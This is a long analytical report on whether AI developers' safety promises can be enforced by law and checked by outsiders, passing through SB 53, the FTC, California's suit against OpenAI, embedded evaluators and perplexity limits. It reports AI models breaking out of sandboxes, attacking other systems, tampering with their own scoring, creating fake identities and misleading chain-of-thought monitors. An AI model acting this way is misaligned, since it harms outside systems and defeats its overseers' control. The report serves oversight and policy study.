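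The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after the reruns, because the model continued the attack in most of them. On August 31, Anthropic had already blamed the models' reasoning and recklessness as well as an operational failure. In September, after these experiments, Anthropic withdrew its original claim about what the models had believed.

By then much of the work had resumed. Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as well as its hacking tests. On August 31 it announced that the tests and most of the training were running again, with new monitors that could block an escape attempt before it took effect. Some training remained paused until staff could review it by hand or finish an improved monitor. Anthropic had set these conditions itself and decided when it had met them. It was still analyzing why the models had behaved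 as they did and planning METR's independent review.

This order has a reasonable defense. Anthropic thinks the break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been sealed, so it could make the tests safer before it fully understood the models. It also found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the same behavior when run on the incidents. But another set of monitors, which read the chain of thought afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. So a chain of thought can mislead a monitor even when nobody has accidentally trained the model to hide things.

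The UK AI Security Institute's tests add some outside evidence. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute reported them after Anthropic's July halt, but the tests may have taken place before it.

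Anthropic also tested whether its spring repairs had helped by training a model on 80 defective environments of the kind it had been removing. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The company suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes that more plausible, but it can't show how many defects the repairs missed.

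### Will and ability

The dates separate the failures that could count against a company's later promises from those that could not.

| Failure | When it happened | When the company found it | Repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chain-of-thought error, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Before the smaller error's disclosure | By April 2026 | No, a late discovery |
| Same error, Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | By April 2026 | No, an error that Anthropic had failed to stop |
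| OpenAI's agents get online again | July 2026, after a partial fix | July 2026 | Yes, with much greater harm |
| Australian website | June 2026 | August 2026 | No, a late discovery |
| OpenAI's model reaches a chatbot | September 2026 | While the run was under way | Yes, with much less harm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | No, a late discovery |

None of these cases looks like a simple failure of will, since both companies made real sacrifices to prevent more failures. OpenAI says its new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. But the known pauses in training lasted weeks at most, and a developer whose nearest rival is six weeks behind can stop for two weeks and still lead. The pauses are good evidence that both companies will accept a short delay after an embarrassing accident, but much weaker evidence that either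 would let a rival overtake it.

The companies mostly lacked the ability to prevent these failures, which tended to occur where they had not been checking. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not the test that went wrong. Anthropic hardened its own systems while a contractor's systems were open to the internet.

A company's willingness to prevent failures still matters, because it chooses how hard to look for them. If Redwood's estimate is right, Anthropic could have prevented most of its chain-of-thought exposure with a couple of weeks of one person's work. OpenAI could have monitored its hacking tests before July but chose to use its computing power elsewhere. Each company decided what to check first while it was also trying to build better models quickly, though neither intended the result.

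Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so comparing them by counting incidents is risky. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was assembling records for METR, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Outsiders found some of OpenAI's incidents, but only because its agents had left traces on public websites. An error in which a grader reads the wrong text leaves no such trace, and Redwood could criticize Anthropic's error only because Anthropic disclosed it.

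## Can the law hold a developer to its own promise?

Publishing a safety policy does not usually create a contract, so people who relied on the policy have little basis to sue if the developer ignores it. Lawmakers have given such policies some force in other ways. A government can punish a company for misleading the public, require it to follow whatever framework it publishes, or let it comply with a statute by signing a code.

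| Law | What the enforcer must show | Who can act | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | A statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually no fine for a first deception, then about $53,000 for each violation of an FTC order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Attorney general and some local prosecutors (people who lost money can sue, but not for penalties) | $2,500 per violation, with no overall cap |
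| California's SB 53 | Failure to publish a framework, follow it, report incidents or tell the truth about compliance | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A negligent or intentional breach of the Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

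### A broken promise as deception

The FTC has often used section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information the company had promised to keep private. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order not to mislead its users again. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The SEC had similar orders against Citigroup and other banks but never enforced them.

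Suppose a developer tells its customers that it will stop training at a stated danger threshold, then secretly trains past it. The FTC could argue that the company deceived customers by keeping the promise on its website after breaking it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' choices, which is difficult if most of them bought the product to write emails. The people who rely most on the promise, such as legislators and rival developers, are not consumers.

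If the developer instead publicly withdraws the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it is no longer telling anyone something false. Deception law therefore works much better against secret breaches than against open withdrawals.

### A "morally binding" accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, could test this route. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it, along with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company undertakes to:

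- run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that ensure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

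Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the FTC could still punish companies that break their promises, because they made them publicly. Cato likes this arrangement because developers can adapt their methods and choose their auditors without a government license.

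The Cato Institute also found that nobody has specified who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or what happens to a new developer that never signed. It worries that this vagueness would let the executive branch punish companies with little justification.

The FTC could easily prove that a company had hired no auditor, but it would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not robust, especially as companies may choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*. Another break-in would not prove this either, since the companies promised controls rather than results. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not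 the FTC.

Critics want legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race would reduce the risks. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the similar White House commitments of 2023, told the journalist Sanger (2026) that the people who drafted them already knew voluntary pledges would not be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

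The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus on it "elusive." In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. At the start of December, no federal statute required a developer to have a safety framework or to follow one.

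### A duty to follow one's own rules

California has come closest to making a safety framework enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

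SB 53 removes several of the FTC's difficulties. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone read the framework, believed it or bought anything because of it. An employee who reports a danger can sue if the company retaliates, which makes the state more likely to learn of a hidden breach. But a developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

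SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. This requirement didn't cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, because they physically harmed nobody. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this omission a mistake.

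New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as High for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

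The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row describes High hacking ability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards required for models that have it. The safeguards required for any large-scale use of such a model inside OpenAI include protection against misalignment, which means a model working against its developer's intentions.

According to the column on harms, a model that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's control of every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

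The Midas Project reads the row to mean that OpenAI needs the misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High for hacking. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it needed these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It said it had recently realized that the framework's wording was "ambiguous."

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI put the words about autonomy in the column on harms, although it wrote other conditions, such as "for external deployment," directly into the list of safeguards. A second table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any tracked field, so on OpenAI's reading the rule for hacking would add very little. At least one outside reader had understood the rule the same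 way as the Midas Project ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted in April 2025, lists the misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High hacking ability, though it adds "probably."

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework describes its safeguards as specific to particular risks, and the only harm in that row that clearly involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, there may be little point in guarding against what it would do alone. But OpenAI explained its reading only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the company was calling the rule ambiguous rather than admitting that it had neither followed the rule nor changed it beforehand.

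Even on OpenAI's reading, it is unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had been more cautious about hacking, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

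OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the misalignment report its framework describes. So if the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI very probably broke its own rule.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had this safeguard properly in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). By early December, California had announced no action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had decided which reading was right.

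### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

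The state is therefore treating OpenAI's safety assurances much as the FTC treated Facebook's privacy promises. This approach covers everything the company told the public, whether or not it was in a framework. The penalties could also be larger than under SB 53. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person deceived. If a court did so and found that OpenAI had deceived a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though judges can set a much lower figure.

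The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company works. Such an order might matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not amend it on its own, as it can its framework, and a judge could hold the company in contempt for violating it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, but also relies on the company's admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that investigates itself thoroughly can produce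 evidence against itself, which gives other companies a reason to investigate themselves less thoroughly. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Signing the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

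A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. If the developer then ignores the code, it loses that defense, but the European Commission must still show that the developer broke the Act itself. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act, so it gained less by refusing than a company that stays out of a purely voluntary agreement.

A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. This leaves the developer much discretion, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, since August 2026, impose fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times the SB 53 maximum for a single violation.

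### Will developers promise less?

If a developer can be fined for breaking a promise but not for never making it, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Precise promises are the riskiest. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher could point out this discrepancy in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* because xAI had published a number, which a cautious lawyer would now tell the company to leave out.

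Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks Anthropic has already responded to SB 53 in this way. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its detailed promises in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than that policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

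OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its official framework under SB 53. The new document's highest tier for hacking has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The new document's section on safeguards has no such requirement, and the document allows OpenAI to approve continued development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

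This is fairly strong evidence that developers put less into documents the state can enforce, but weaker evidence that SB 53 made them promise less overall. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, and Anthropic mainly attributed its later retreat from pausing to competitors. OpenAI also gives an innocent reason for having two documents, saying that its own policy uses different definitions and goes beyond what the law requires.

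Keeping a promise out of the official framework also gives a company only limited protection. SB 53 separately forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, and California's lawsuit does not depend on the official framework either. To be legally safe, a developer would have to say less everywhere, including to the recruits and customers it wants to impress.

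Lawmakers can also set a minimum for what developers promise. SB 53 lists topics that every framework must cover, and the European code names four risks that developers must assess. OpenAI does not track two of these risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, under its Preparedness Framework, but the law made it include both in its newer document.

But a law can require a company to cover a topic without making it set a strict rule. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable." In September the Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53 again, because it had published no tiers for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

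Gallagher concludes that someone other than the developers should write the standards. She compares this with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know which standards are best. Gallagher partly agrees, which is why she would give the technical work to specialists.

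Developers have asked for stricter laws. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls. In November Amodei went further and proposed a federal law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

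These requests show that a developer may accept a rule that also binds its rivals, even if it is reluctant to bind itself alone. The requests can also serve the developer's interests. OpenAI was already paying for better monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, so a legal duty to monitor would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not started. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, said such rules could protect established developers from smaller ones but might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

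## Can outsiders check that a developer is holding back?

A developer that keeps a promise of restraint does nothing that outsiders can observe. Western monitors could detect the Soviet Union's large nuclear explosions in 1961 from a distance, but a secretly restarted training run produces no such signal. It runs in the developer's own or rented data centers, on the same kinds of chips that serve its customers. Inspectors who find nothing wrong learn only about the records they examined, and if the promise has no end date, the developer can still break it the following week.

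For example, outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its filing to sell shares, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the commentator believes the company did postpone something, but outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for the dates.

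Under another rule Anthropic adopted at the same time, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, but even Anthropic's own staff might struggle to apply that exemption, because engineers who use the new model to find defects in training environments may make the next model both safer and more capable.

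### What different promises leave in view

| The developer promises not to | Traces of a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | The product itself | Anyone |
| Start a training run above a stated size | Chips, electricity and weeks of data-center time | Cloud companies, or an inspector with usage records |
| Use a new model in its own research | Internal usage logs | Staff and embedded evaluators |
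| Train on the chain of thought | Some code and the training records | Someone who reads both and knows what to look for |

Promises about releases are the easiest to check, but they apply late in a model's life. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a promise about releases would not have covered the break-in. A developer can also race without releasing anything. To check promises about training and internal use, someone needs access to the developer's internal operations.

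### Evaluators inside the building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. He wanted every frontier developer to give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments. He committed Anthropic to this on September 12, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

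Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

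Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's people may also work with other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR must keep the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If the risk teams can see how staff use a new model, METR should be able to check the 14-day rule.

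Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is so far in the highest, and other evaluators get less access. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now in that tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge.

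OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The terms, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
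| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examining the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know where the gap is.

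Access to staff is the most disputed part. An employee who isn't on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

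Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the task that Amodei had put first. Even four favorable reports would therefore be little evidence that OpenAI was keeping a promise to hold back. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

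### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost." In early October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people interviewed by Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

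METR and Redwood Research have been unusually frank about this pressure. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI's redactions and their own edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

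METR doesn't depend on the companies for its income, which is the best reply to the objection. It accepts no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors are individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In November, for example, it judged that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. But METR could still lose access to the models by being too critical, and donors can't replace that access.

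This reply works less well for some of the others. Anthropic says that evaluators should have no stake in the company and not depend on it financially. Its first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work, though he also mentions a report that the firm turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. If true, this suggests that Goodfire is under little pressure to please OpenAI.

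Developers have a reason to want some control. Evaluators who move between rivals could carry secrets with them, and attackers could steal secrets from the evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The companies and evaluators have discussed having staff watch the evaluators. That would protect secrets, but it might stop an employee from reporting a broken promise.

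### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, and the agency that sends them has legal power over the bank. Anthropic invited METR, which can publish a finding that Anthropic broke its word but can't order the company to stop a training run.

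Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the banking analogy is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners with decades of practice. He argues that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up. He would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

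INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, sent about 20 people to inspect a single plant for two weeks. METR has six people covering an entire company, but they stay longer and, unlike INPO, can publish what they find. However, INPO had insurers and a federal regulator to back it up. The Joint Commitment that developers signed at the White House calls for outside auditors but doesn't specify how they should work, so a developer that ignored its evaluators would mainly risk embarrassment.

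### What a sample can find

Six people can't read everything, so they have to sample. If a share f of a company's training records contains a fault, a record chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − f. An evaluator who checks n records at random will find at least one faulty record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error affected about 8 percent of training episodes, so an evaluator who checked 100 episodes would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding it. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, 100 checks would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, the evaluator would need 36 checks for the larger error and about 30,000 for the smaller. Finding 100 clean records doesn't show that a fault is absent, because a sample of that size would miss a fault affecting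 3 percent of all records about one time in 20.

The formula holds only if the evaluator recognizes the fault every time it appears. If a reader notices only one faulty record in ten, the 8 percent error is as hard to catch as a 0.8 percent error, and the chance of catching it in 100 checks drops to about 55 percent. An evaluator who had never thought of training on the chain of thought might read all 100 records and see nothing odd. Automated readers, such as the Claude models that Anthropic used after its break-ins, make large samples practical, but somebody then has to find out what they miss.

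Sampling also requires a complete set of transcripts. Anthropic's July review left out some tests with internet access, so no amount of sampling from the transcripts it covered could have found a break-in during the omitted tests. METR and Redwood noticed the same problem at OpenAI, which required some knowledge of what the set should have contained.

A developer may break a promise to hold back only once, so a random inspection can easily miss it. If a company carries out 1,000 training runs in a year and one of them is forbidden, an evaluator who inspects 100 at random has a 10 percent chance of picking it. The evaluator would do better to start with the runs that used the most computing power. If the company has left the forbidden run off its list of runs, the evaluator needs another record to check the list against, such as the total use of the company's chips.

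### Counting computing power

Large training runs need many specialized chips, so computing power is one of the few inputs that outsiders might measure. The number of operations in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an invented but realistic figure, a developer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and one with 100,000 would need about 29 days.

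An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could rule out some breaches without seeing any code. Sales records, electricity use and the size of the buildings would help the inspector estimate the number, whether at a rival company or in a foreign country. Researchers have also proposed that chips, or devices attached to them, keep tamper-resistant logs, which an inspector could compare with the developer's account of its work.

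Counting a developer's chips gives only an upper limit on how much training it could be doing, because the same chips can also answer customers' questions. An inspector needs records of what the chips were doing, and a developer will worry that those records reveal its methods. The developer might also hide training by renting chips abroad or splitting one run into several. An inspection system would have to handle these problems while protecting secrets that rival companies and governments badly want.

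No such system connects the leading developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last in his plan, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible," and singles out verification as a challenge.

Even a perfect count of training operations might measure the wrong thing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's SB 53 uses that figure to decide which developers it covers. A rule against training any single model above that size would have allowed most of these models. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability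 out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit also allows more capable models every year.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model instead. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits could rise as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman thought the best basis for the limits was perplexity, used alongside other tests.

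Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. A lower score is better. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because pretraining consists of reducing it.

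*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the scores of the company's models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

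For an inspector, this has an advantage over a threshold such as "able to attack a power grid." The developer can follow the score during training and stop as it nears the limit, without having to build and test the dangerous model first. Nobody has to establish what the developer intended. But neither OpenAI document specifies a number for the first limit or who would enforce it.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a sentence into ten tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, while another splits it into eight with an average of 1.1. The second has the worse score per token but predicts the sentence slightly better, because its total loss is 8.8 rather than 9. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but a model trained on text more like the test would still have an advantage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes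 Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, not their heights.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's published scores with an index that combines many tests of ability, on which higher is better:

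| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical perplexity but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of almost three years of progress.

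Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later techniques draw them out, so a limit on perplexity restrains the source of surprising new abilities. OpenAI's scores have also been falling quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrain developers more now than it would have in 2024. But o3 shows that developers can draw a great deal out of an old base model, and nobody knows how much remains in the current base models.

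Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) playfully suggest that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its score would understate its ability. Choosing the test text in secret would make some tricks harder, but not this one, since nearly any text contains the letter. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. They think a limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing development.

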